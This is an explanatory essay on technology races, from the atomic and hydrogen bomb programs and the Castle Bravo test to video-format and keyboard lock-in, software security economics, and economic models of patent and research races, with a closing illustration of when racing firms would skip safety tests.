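By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no progress toward a bomb. In January 1944 Groves replied that he could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility of error. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of them that it had been in one. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945.

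The project did not slow down during 1944, as it should have if fear of Germany had been its only reason to hurry. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and according to Wellerstein no other scientist there left when the German threat ended. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives the reasons he heard for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. His account is a recollection, 40 years later, of people he disagreed with.

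Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The bombs also had to be ready before the war ended if they were to affect it. The first test took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Expectations about how the race with Germany would end had helped start the rush to build the bomb, but by then other motives were enough to sustain it.

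Belfield estimates that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and suggests that international control might have been easier to agree on after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculation, but it points to a risk that the ignition question leaves out, which is that a project can make its test safe and still introduce a dangerous weapon at a bad time.

### A monopoly of four years

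The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, according to a history published by the CIA, an American intelligence report had repeated the forecast that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Klaus Fuchs, a spy on the British team at Los Alamos, had helped the Soviet program by giving Moscow detailed knowledge of how the plutonium bomb worked.

According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders wanted to keep their test secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up. They did not know that the United States could detect the traces of a nuclear explosion. President Truman announced the test, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, reviewed its plans. A memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, records that the Commission asked Truman whether to develop a hydrogen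 bomb, or "Super", that could obliterate 100 or more square miles.

The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In the same report, they were dissatisfied with how much material for atomic bombs the country was producing, so they were not against competing as such (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But the majority thought the hydrogen bomb was in "a totally different category" because only the difficulty of delivering it limited its power (Oppenheimer, 1949, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, disagreed. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive), he pointed out that scientists had also described the atomic bomb as uniquely destructive when they first proposed it.

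The two sides disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb was another technology that a country either has or lacks, or just a bigger bomb. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. The physicist Herbert York later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, so this lead was even shorter than the first.

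### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners of the test, named Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but the yield was 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), fallout sickened people on nearby islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. It also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September of an illness that the radiation may have made worse. Their boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, whose size the US Navy had set to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health.

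Ord traces the error to the bomb's lithium fuel. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would add nothing to the explosion, but it added more than the form of lithium they were counting on. The National Security Archive, however, wrote in 2014 that the reason for the miscalculation was still classified. Ord sees the mistake as a reason to doubt the ignition calculations of 1942. By 1954 the American weapons scientists had spent much longer on their calculations and knew more about fusion, but they still made a major error.

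The comparison is only partly fair, because a yield forecast aims at the most likely value, while LA-602 deliberately exaggerates the danger. But the mistake Ord describes was leaving out a reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions gives no protection against one that nobody has considered. LA-602 acknowledges this gap by mentioning the distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning".

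### Safety in the sprint and in the rivalry

A race can be dangerous even when nobody expects a finish. Nobody expected one in the arms race when the Castle Bravo test caused the worst radiological accident in the history of American nuclear testing. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviets invaded, although he knew that this raised the risk of an unintended war. Early-warning systems falsely reported attacks. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two.

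The clearest safety achievement of the race to build the bomb was the calculations of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but most of the lasting safety measures date from the arms race that followed. From the early 1960s the United States fitted some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a warhead without a secret code. The locks somewhat reduce readiness, because a crew without the code cannot fire. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed underground tests.

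This difference could have little to do with the expected ending. The wartime sprint lasted about three years, while the test ban came 18 years after the first test. The wartime project also had nobody to make an agreement with, since Hitler was an unlikely partner and Germany had no bomb program large enough to limit. The hazards differed too. Igniting the atmosphere could happen only once, so the physicists had to work out beforehand whether a bomb could do it, whereas governments could learn from fallout and accidents, though these harmed people.

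The lack of a finish line also did not make the rivals willing to stop. After the Castle Bravo test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations for one. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium in April 1954 because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might cheat during a pause and catch up.

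Publicity probably did more for safety than the arms race's lack of a finish. The scientists and officials who considered in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere kept the question secret, so no outsider could challenge their answer. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department also tried to control what people learned about the Castle Bravo test, but the fishermen exposed to its fallout came home sick and told their story. According to the National Security Archive, the disaster helped start the movement that led to the test ban nine years later.

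## Video recorders and desktop software: when buyers settle on one technology

Governments decided how long the nuclear arms race lasted, but in a consumer market, buyers can end a race by choosing one technology so often that its rivals are no longer worth making. This tends to happen when a technology has network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, and a type of computer becomes more useful as more people write programs for it.

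In such a race, a technology that gets far enough ahead wins the remaining buyers almost automatically. Developers who expect this have a reason to hurry at the start, even if they would have years to improve the product afterward.

### Two kinds of buyer

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how buyers settle on one technology in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Four leading journals had turned down an earlier version over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*.

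In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, the R buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S buyers, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose a buyer's own preference is worth 2 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If A is 15 adopters ahead, its lead is worth only 1.5, so an S buyer, who prefers B, still takes B. If A is 21 ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, and the S buyer takes A. From then on everyone takes A and its lead grows with each purchase, so the market is locked in. To override a preference, a lead must exceed the value of the preference divided by the value each adopter adds, which is 20 here.

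Until then, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R buyer arrives and down by one whenever an S buyer does, like a running score of coin tosses. One side eventually gets 21 ahead, which takes 441 buyers on average, the square of 21. A technology's chance of winning rises steadily with its lead, from 50 percent when the two are level to 74 percent when it is 10 ahead. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead, a lead of 11 is enough, and the market settles after 121 buyers on average. Stronger network effects therefore settle the market sooner and make early sales matter more.

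Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could predict that one technology would win, but not which. The winner may not be the better one. Suppose that all buyers have the same tastes, that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer, and that B is worth 8 plus 0.2 for each earlier buyer. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and every later buyer does the same for the same reason. After 50 purchases A is worth 15 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 18 if those 50 people had chosen it.

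Lock-in is also hard to undo. In the original example, once A is 100 adopters ahead, even an S buyer does better with A by 8 points, so a government would have to make B more than 8 points more attractive for that buyer to choose it. Arthur warns in an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that a small subsidy to a technology that has fallen behind has no effect, while a large one can drive out the leader.

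This result depends on each adopter making a technology more valuable to later buyers. If adopters add no value, a case economists call constant returns, each buyer follows their own taste. One technology can still get ahead, but its lead grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 buyers, a typical lead is about 100 buyers, which gives the leader 50.5 percent of the market.

With diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the best dam sites run out. If each adopter subtracts 0.1, R buyers turn to B as soon as A is 21 ahead, and A's lead shrinks again. Each technology ends up with about half the market.

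Arthur's model leaves out strategy. Nobody owns A or B, so no firm can cut prices or recruit allies, and buyers look only at past sales, not at what they expect others to buy. In the best-known race between two home video formats, the formats had owners, and their decisions mattered a great deal.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony introduced the Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with the rival VHS format in 1976. The machines were similar in cost and performance, but a cassette made for one did not work in the other. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give the output of both formats for every year of the contest.

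| Year | Beta recorders (thousands) | VHS recorders (thousands) | Beta's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
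| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 2% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

From 1978 on, the figures look like the lock-in Arthur described, with VHS, the leader, gaining share every year. Beta's output still grew until 1984 because the whole market was growing so fast, and that growth may have hidden how badly Beta was doing.

The first three years fit this explanation less well. By the end of 1977, manufacturers had made 619,000 Beta recorders and 449,000 VHS recorders, so Beta should have kept its lead if buyers had cared strongly about what other people owned.

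Cusumano and his co-authors attribute the reversal to alliances. Sony began preparing its factories before it asked other companies to adopt its format, and in 1975 it refused Hitachi a license. It also refused to build recorders for other firms to sell under their own names. JVC built such recorders and let its partners help refine the format. By the end of 1976 it had recruited Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its much larger parent, Matsushita.

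Playing time mattered too. The first Betamax recorded for only one hour. In February 1977 the American company RCA asked Matsushita for a recorder that could tape a football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on it and reached four hours in two months, though people at JVC objected that the picture suffered. Several other American brands then joined VHS because they expected RCA's choice to become the standard. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for the Beta group.

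Network effects among viewers came later. Most early owners recorded television programs to watch afterward, and blank cassettes were easy to buy in both formats. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners bought no prerecorded tapes. Beta's share had already fallen to 32 percent by 1981, before film rental took off. As rental grew, shops stocked more VHS tapes because more people had VHS recorders, and buyers chose VHS because the shops had more tapes. In 1984 Zenith, the leading American television brand, switched from Beta to VHS, and in 1985 Beta's share fell to 8 percent. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won without the rental boom, but that Beta might have survived as a second format.

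Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, also doubts that the early lead decided the outcome. In Park's simulations of the American market, neither format reached a critical mass that its rival could not have overcome.

VHS won, but no single company controlled the market. In 1984 Matsushita made 25 percent of all recorders in the two formats, JVC 17 percent and Hitachi 15 percent. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988. According to a teaching case from NYU's Stern School of Business, JVC earned little from winning because it had shared the technology so openly.

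### The QWERTY dispute

VHS may have been slightly worse than Beta, since Cusumano and his co-authors suspect that Beta had the better picture. But economists have argued far more about the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argues in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists and employers settled on an inferior layout and could not switch to a better one.

Christopher Sholes, who patented an early typewriter, rearranged its keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington put the machine on the market. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. New typewriters without typebars did not need the layout, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters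 without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington machines. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily relearn the keys, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. As with VHS, many firms kept competing after the design had won.

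David calls QWERTY "the wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. In those experiments, the gain in efficiency covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reply that records of typing experiments and studies by ergonomists offer virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future, since some things last a long time, but rejects the bolder claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested that claim in a laboratory and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes them as concluding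 that the danger exists mainly "in the minds of theorists" and hardly at all in real markets. But a laboratory can't reproduce the years of training and habit that are central to David's explanation.

The critics mainly dispute how bad QWERTY is. Whether early events made it the standard is a separate question, which Kay (2011) studied in *Separating Myth from Probability* using probability theory and electronic search experiments, finding strong support for David and Arthur. This question matters more for racing developers, because if early sales can decide the winner, developers have a reason to hurry whether or not the best design wins.

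### What keeps several technologies alive

Strong and varied tastes make lock-in harder. In Arthur's model, if a preference were worth 20 points instead of 2, only a lead of more than 200 would override it. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, and mills had access to different grades.

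Network effects can also stop growing. Suppose each adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value, but only up to the fifteenth adopter. A technology can then gain at most 1.5 points from its users, which is too little to outweigh a preference worth 2 points, so both technologies survive however large one's lead.

A converter lets users of one technology benefit from what others have built for its rival. Apple's IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. Dvorak typists no longer needed a special machine, but other typists still had to relearn the keys to switch, and Paul David suspected that few would bother. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) describes how newcomers in software look for ways to reuse the programs and services built around the leading product, while its owner tries to make it incompatible and hard to copy.

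Some users can use more than one technology. A shopper can carry two credit cards, and a person can use two AI chatbots, so one product's success need not displace the other. Buying a second video recorder to play the other format was expensive, since the first Betamax cost about $800. Film companies could release the same title in both formats, but they had less reason to as Beta declined.

### Shipping first and fixing later

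Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this economics to security flaws in software. Software has network effects, it is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, and customers find it costly to switch products. Anderson argues that such markets tend to end with one dominant firm, so it is extremely important to enter them quickly. He therefore considers it often perfectly rational to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", a policy that critics blamed on Bill Gates's character.

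A variation on Arthur's example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose B's developer spends extra time making its product secure, and the security is worth 1 extra point to every buyer. S buyers now prefer B by 3 points, and R buyers prefer A by only 1. If both products appear on the same day, B wins 74 percent of the time. If A appears first and sells 10 copies before B arrives, each has an even chance of winning. If A sells 31 copies first, it wins for certain, although the average buyer would be better off with B.

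Real buyers often can't judge how secure a product is. If they can't see B's extra point, B gains no customers by being careful and only loses from the delay. Anderson compares this with the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so good cars disappear from sale.

Security can also put off developers, whose programs attract buyers to a new system. The growing supply of software for the PC helped it squeeze Apple's Mac out of most markets. Strict controls on what a program may do would have made developers' work harder, and Anderson gives this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 had little or no built-in security. Windows NT had access controls, but most programs ran with enough privileges to make the controls irrelevant.

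Being first to market does not guarantee an advantage. Sony shipped Betamax first, but its recorder played for too short a time, and it lost. Viewers had little reason to care which recorder other people owned until film rental grew, whereas computer buyers needed programs written by other people from the start. Anderson's argument is strongest where network effects begin early.

Safety also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Anderson found that American banks, which had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal was mistaken or lying, had much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security but used the money better. The European banks were careless without racing to dominate a market, and winning such a race would not have made them more careful. Fixing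 a product later also works only if the damage can be repaired. Microsoft could send customers a correction for a faulty program, but no such remedy exists for the disasters in Armstrong's race model.

### Microsoft's security effort of 2002

Microsoft changed its priorities soon after Anderson's paper. On January 15, 2002, Gates told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and complained that Microsoft had taken years to stop its email program from launching malicious files.

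After the memo, Microsoft halted development of its next server version of Windows for 10 to 12 weeks while programmers searched the code for flaws (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*). Training more than 13,000 Windows employees cost over $200 million, according to Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”*. The company later built security checks into every stage of development, as Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

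Microsoft counted 40 security bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server, and 9 in the first 320 days of Windows Server 2003. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports a similar drop, from 62 bulletins to 24, though Michael Howard of Microsoft was careful not to claim too much. Bulletins are a rough measure, because one can cover several flaws and Microsoft decided when to issue them, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the new server was safer.

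Microsoft won first and made security its top priority afterward, which fits Anderson's argument well. Dominance probably made the change easier, since a company with a strong rival would have found it harder to stop work for 10 weeks. The new rules also called for disabling little-used features by default and giving programs as few privileges as possible. Anderson expected restrictions like these to drive developers away from a system still trying to attract them. Askell and her co-authors would also predict such a shift from a leader far ahead of its competitors.

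But dominance does not explain why the change came in 2002, because Microsoft had beaten Apple years earlier and kept shipping insecure software. In February 2002 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Schneier on Security* that security had steadily worsened over the decade that Microsoft ignored it. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to a series of attacks, including the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001.

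Gates was also worried about a new market. Microsoft wanted businesses to adopt .NET, its system for building online services, and he warned in the memo that people would be unwilling or unable to use it unless they could trust it. Windows customers would have found it hard to switch to another system, but nothing yet tied them to .NET.

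## Research races with many prizes

VHS won because buyers, shops and manufacturers kept adding to its lead. A race between research laboratories can end without this kind of lock-in, because the laboratory that is behind must repeatedly decide whether catching up is worth the money. If it gives up, the leader stays ahead without doing anything more, but if it continues, the two can keep overtaking each other as long as there is more to discover.

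Economists have modeled this decision since the early 1980s, mostly to find out when competition in research turns into monopoly. Firms in these models choose how much to spend or whether to stay in the race, but not how safely to work, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. The simplest models have one prize, a patent.

### A small headstart

Suppose a patent is worth 10, each research step costs 3, and two firms can each take one step per round. The leader needs two more steps and the laggard needs three. Without a rival, the laggard would spend 9 to win 10, a profit of 1. But the leader can finish a round earlier, and it won't drop out. Once it is one step from the patent, it will certainly pay 3 to win 10, and because it knows this in advance, it pays for the first step too. The laggard would get nothing for its money, so it quits at once.

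Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues call this outcome ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small headstart. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), they show that it can happen even when luck decides who makes the discovery. In their first model, a firm's chance of success at any moment rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm that starts slightly later drops out even though its chance is almost as good as its rival's, provided that the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both continued to the end.

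In a race between two firms, both lose money at first, when success is unlikely. As a firm gains experience, it can eventually expect to break even from then on, even if its rival stays in. The firm that started first reaches that point first and has no reason to leave afterward, while the other still faces a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the later starter doesn't spend money on the race.

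Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race for one prize often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

In Armstrong's race model, by contrast, a close second makes the leader drop its precautions. Teams in that model pay nothing to compete and never leave, whereas a patent race costs money every round, so a close second may quit.

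### How a laggard gets ahead

The laggard in the example quits because the leader is sure to stay ahead. It might stay if it had a chance q of a breakthrough that won the patent in a single round. A round costs 3 and brings in 10q on average, so the laggard stays if q is above 30 percent. If the breakthrough only puts it one step from the patent and drives the rival out, it still has to pay 3 for the last step. The breakthrough is then worth 7, so the laggard stays only if q is above about 43 percent.

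Fudenberg and his co-authors describe two ways a laggard can get such a chance. The first is luck partway through the race. Suppose a patent worth 10 requires two discoveries, working on either costs a firm 1 a year, and the second takes a firm two years on average. A firm working alone on the second discovery can expect a profit of 10 − 2 = 8. If both firms are working on it, each has a one-in-two chance of winning and the race lasts one year on average, so each can expect 5 − 1 = 4.

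While neither firm has made the first discovery, it is worth 8, so even a firm with a 15 percent chance a year of making it can expect 1.2 a year from trying, which is more than the cost of 1. Once one firm has made it, a rival with a 20 percent chance a year of making it too can expect only about 0.8 a year, so the rival quits. In a race between these two firms, the weaker one makes the discovery first 43 percent of the time, and the stronger one then quits.

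The other way to overtake is through secrecy. In another of the paper's models, a firm can take one step in each round, or sprint and take two, and it learns its rival's move only after the round ends. Suppose a step costs 1, a sprint costs 3 and the patent is worth 10. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. If both finish in the same round, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

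The laggard would sprint and tie if the leader always took the cheap single step, and would quit if the leader always sprinted, in which case the leader would be wasting money on sprinting. So in equilibrium both choose at random. The leader takes the single step 60 percent of the time, the laggard quits 60 percent of the time, and the laggard wins about one race in eight.

A firm two or more steps behind can't draw level in a single round, so it drops out and the leader slows to the cheap pace. Two firms that are level near the finish both sprint. A larger prize makes them start sprinting earlier. If the patent is worth 20, they sprint over the last six steps instead of the last two, but a firm two steps behind still drops out.

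If firms could see each other's work almost immediately, even a one-step lead would end this race, so secrecy keeps them competing. What firms know also affects how carefully they compete. In Armstrong's model, the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability.

### Who works harder

In the models so far, a firm either quits or races at one of at most two speeds. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let firms choose any level of effort and assume that progress depends partly on luck. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

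Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives a simple reason for the second result. Suppose that being ahead is worth 10, being level 5 and being behind 0, and that a firm can gain or lose only one place in a round. When the firms are level, each could end the round with 10 or with 0, so each has 10 at stake. When one is ahead, the leader can lose only 5 and the laggard can gain only 5, so both have less at stake.

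In the last round this makes the leader and the laggard work equally hard. In earlier rounds the leader works harder, because if the laggard catches up, the leader will have to spend heavily to compete. Rasmusen abandoned the paper because so many similar ones were coming out.

Economists call a race increasing dominance when the leader works harder and its lead tends to grow, and action-reaction when the laggard works harder and the lead tends to change hands. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, argues that real races often look like action-reaction. After Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started as the underdog, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner in 2000, though the two sides announced their drafts together.

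Doraszelski's explanation is that past research keeps working for a firm. In the model, the chance of a discovery at any moment is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current effort, z is its accumulated knowledge, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each counts. If γ is 0, past work is worthless and neither firm can really be ahead. If γ is positive, a firm that knows a lot may make the discovery even if it does little this month, so it eases off. The follower has no such cushion and eventually works harder than the leader. It may still work less in the early stages if each piece of knowledge makes the next more valuable (ψ above 1). Competition in this model is not always fiercest when the firms are level.

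A lead therefore tends to grow if it is a stage the rival has yet to pass, but the leader may put in less effort if the lead is a stock of knowledge that makes discoveries come sooner even without further research.

### When there is always another prize

Most research doesn't end with one patent. Suppose two firms compete without any last round. In each round a firm that is ahead earns 10, a firm that is behind earns 0, and firms that are level earn 5 each. The size of the lead makes no difference to earnings. Each firm can then pay 4 for an even chance of moving one step forward, and money that comes a round later counts for 10 percent less. One equilibrium looks like this:

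| Position | Expected value of the position | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 100 | Stops investing |
| One step ahead | 64 | Invests |
| Level | 30 | Invests |
| One step behind | 5 | Invests |
| Two steps behind | 0 | Gives up |

A firm two steps behind could pay 4 for an even chance of closing the gap to one step. Being one step behind is worth only 5, so an even chance of getting there a round later is worth about 2.3, and the firm gives up. The leader no longer has to defend its lead, so it stops research too. Firms that start level reach this point after eight rounds on average. This is entrenched leadership, and it doesn't depend on patents or customer loyalty. It comes sooner when research costs more. If each attempt cost 13 instead of 4, a one-step lead would be enough to make the follower give up.

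The main result of *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) is that the gap between two such firms tends to grow or shrink in the direction where their joint payoffs are greater. The table shows why. When one firm is a step ahead, the next change will either put it two ahead, which is worth 100, or bring it back to level, which is worth 30, so it has 70 at stake. Its rival gets 0 or 30 from the same two outcomes, so it has only 30 at stake.

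The difference of 40 is also the difference between the firms' combined value when one is two steps ahead (100) and when they are level (60). This equality holds for any numbers, so if the firms are worth more together when they are far apart, the leader has more at stake and tends to work harder. If level firms were instead worth 45 each and a two-step gap made them worth 70 and 0, the leader would have 25 at stake and the laggard 45, and the gap would tend to close.

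The firms' joint payoff is what they earn together minus what they spend on research. In the table's example, they earn 10 a round between them whatever the gap, so a wide gap is worth more only because they spend less on research. In a real market, earnings also change with the gap. Two level firms selling the same thing may cut prices until neither makes much, while a firm far ahead can charge more, which also favors a growing lead. If the firms sell to different customers, they may earn more in total when both have good products. In the model of Budd and colleagues, leadership therefore lasts when the two firms together earn more, or spend less on research, with one far ahead.

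*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) focuses more on how a firm makes its lead last. The model tracks how many more innovations one of two firms has introduced than the other, and the firms' efforts change the odds of the next innovation. Hörner finds that firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to get out of its rival's reach, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling too far back to catch up.

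Both motives appear in the table. A two-step lead earns no more per round than a one-step lead, but it raises the value of the leader's position from 64 to 100 because the rival gives up. The firm one step behind invests partly to catch up and partly to avoid falling two steps behind, where its position is worth nothing. Hörner also finds that competition is not generally fiercest when firms are closest, unlike in *Racing with Uncertainty*.

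The lead keeps changing hands if no firm can get too far ahead to be caught. Suppose firms in the example can never be more than one step ahead, perhaps because older discoveries leak, and a leader has nothing new to work on until its rival draws level. The firm behind then always finds it worth paying 4 to catch up, and the race never ends. Price competition doesn't necessarily end it either. Giovannetti (2001), in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, finds conditions under which two firms that compete on price take turns adopting the newest technology forever.

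### What people do in these races

*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested in the laboratory whether people behave as the equilibria predict. Participants played research races with several prizes and no known last round, in which investing improved the odds of progress without guaranteeing it. Small changes in the game's parameters determined whether the theory predicted that rivals would keep competing or that one would gain an entrenched lead, with less research overall.

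The players' strategies were much less sensitive, and in most treatments the races tended toward entrenched leadership. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports this tendency in three of the four treatments, with a control treatment as the exception. On average, players also invested more than the theory predicted.

In the table's example, a difference in cost that few people would notice changes the prediction. If a step costs 3.4, a firm two steps behind loses 0.09 on average by trying to catch up, so it always gives up. If a step costs 3.3 and everyone else's choices stay the same, the firm gains 0.19 on average by trying, so it always tries, and a two-step lead no longer ends the race.

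Breitmoser and his colleagues explain the players' behavior with a quantal response model. In such a model people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A common formula for the chance of investing is

1 / (1 + exp(−k × gain from investing))

where k measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. With k at 1, the firm two steps behind would try to catch up 48 percent of the time at a cost of 3.4 and 55 percent at 3.3, whereas the exact theory jumps from never to always. A level firm would lose about 10 by not investing, so it would almost never make that mistake.

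Players in the experiment did invest most when they were close to each other. The 2008 draft of *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* attributes this largely to the payoffs, allowing for some error, rather than to a wish to beat the other player. This suggests that, in real races, closeness raises spending even between competitors who have no ill will toward each other.

Other experiments only partly agree. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, from a paper of the same title, and found limited support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could also learn from a rival's research. Effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and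 lowest for followers. Players who started behind were less likely to win.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) showed that the value of being level also matters. In the experiment, nobody could get more than one point ahead, and a player who was ahead could not invest. The leader received 200 units of play money a round and the laggard nothing. Players who were level received either 100 each or nothing, depending on the treatment. Each race had either an 80 percent or a 10 percent chance of stopping after any round.

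When level players earned nothing, they invested more, because moving ahead raised their earnings by 200 instead of 100. Laggards invested less, because drawing level earned them nothing by itself. The drop was larger in short races, which would probably end before laggards could move ahead. Because of both changes, fewer pairs were level when competition between level players was fiercer.

### Care in a race with many prizes

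An entrenched leader has the least reason to hurry. In the 1983 patent race model, the leader returns to a slower, cheaper pace once its rival drops out. The patent models don't imply that it would use the extra time for testing, since it might slow down only to save money.

Adding a safety choice to the many-prize example gives a rough idea of who would take risks before the race settles. The numbers and the conclusion are an inference and don't come from any of the models. Suppose each step costs 4 again, and a firm can skip a safety test in one round to raise its chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. Skipping the test also creates some chance of a disaster that wipes out all the firm's future earnings. The disaster wouldn't affect the rival, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firms share the hazard.

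| Position | Gain from skipping the test | Highest chance of disaster the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 3.1 | 5 percent |
| Level | 2.7 | 8 percent |
| One step behind | 1.4 | 13 percent |

The leader gains most from skipping the test, because one more success would drive its rival out for good. But it also has the most to lose, so it accepts the least risk. The laggard gains less than half as much, but it accepts more than twice the risk because its future is worth so little. A leader two steps ahead gains nothing from skipping the test, so any added risk is a loss.

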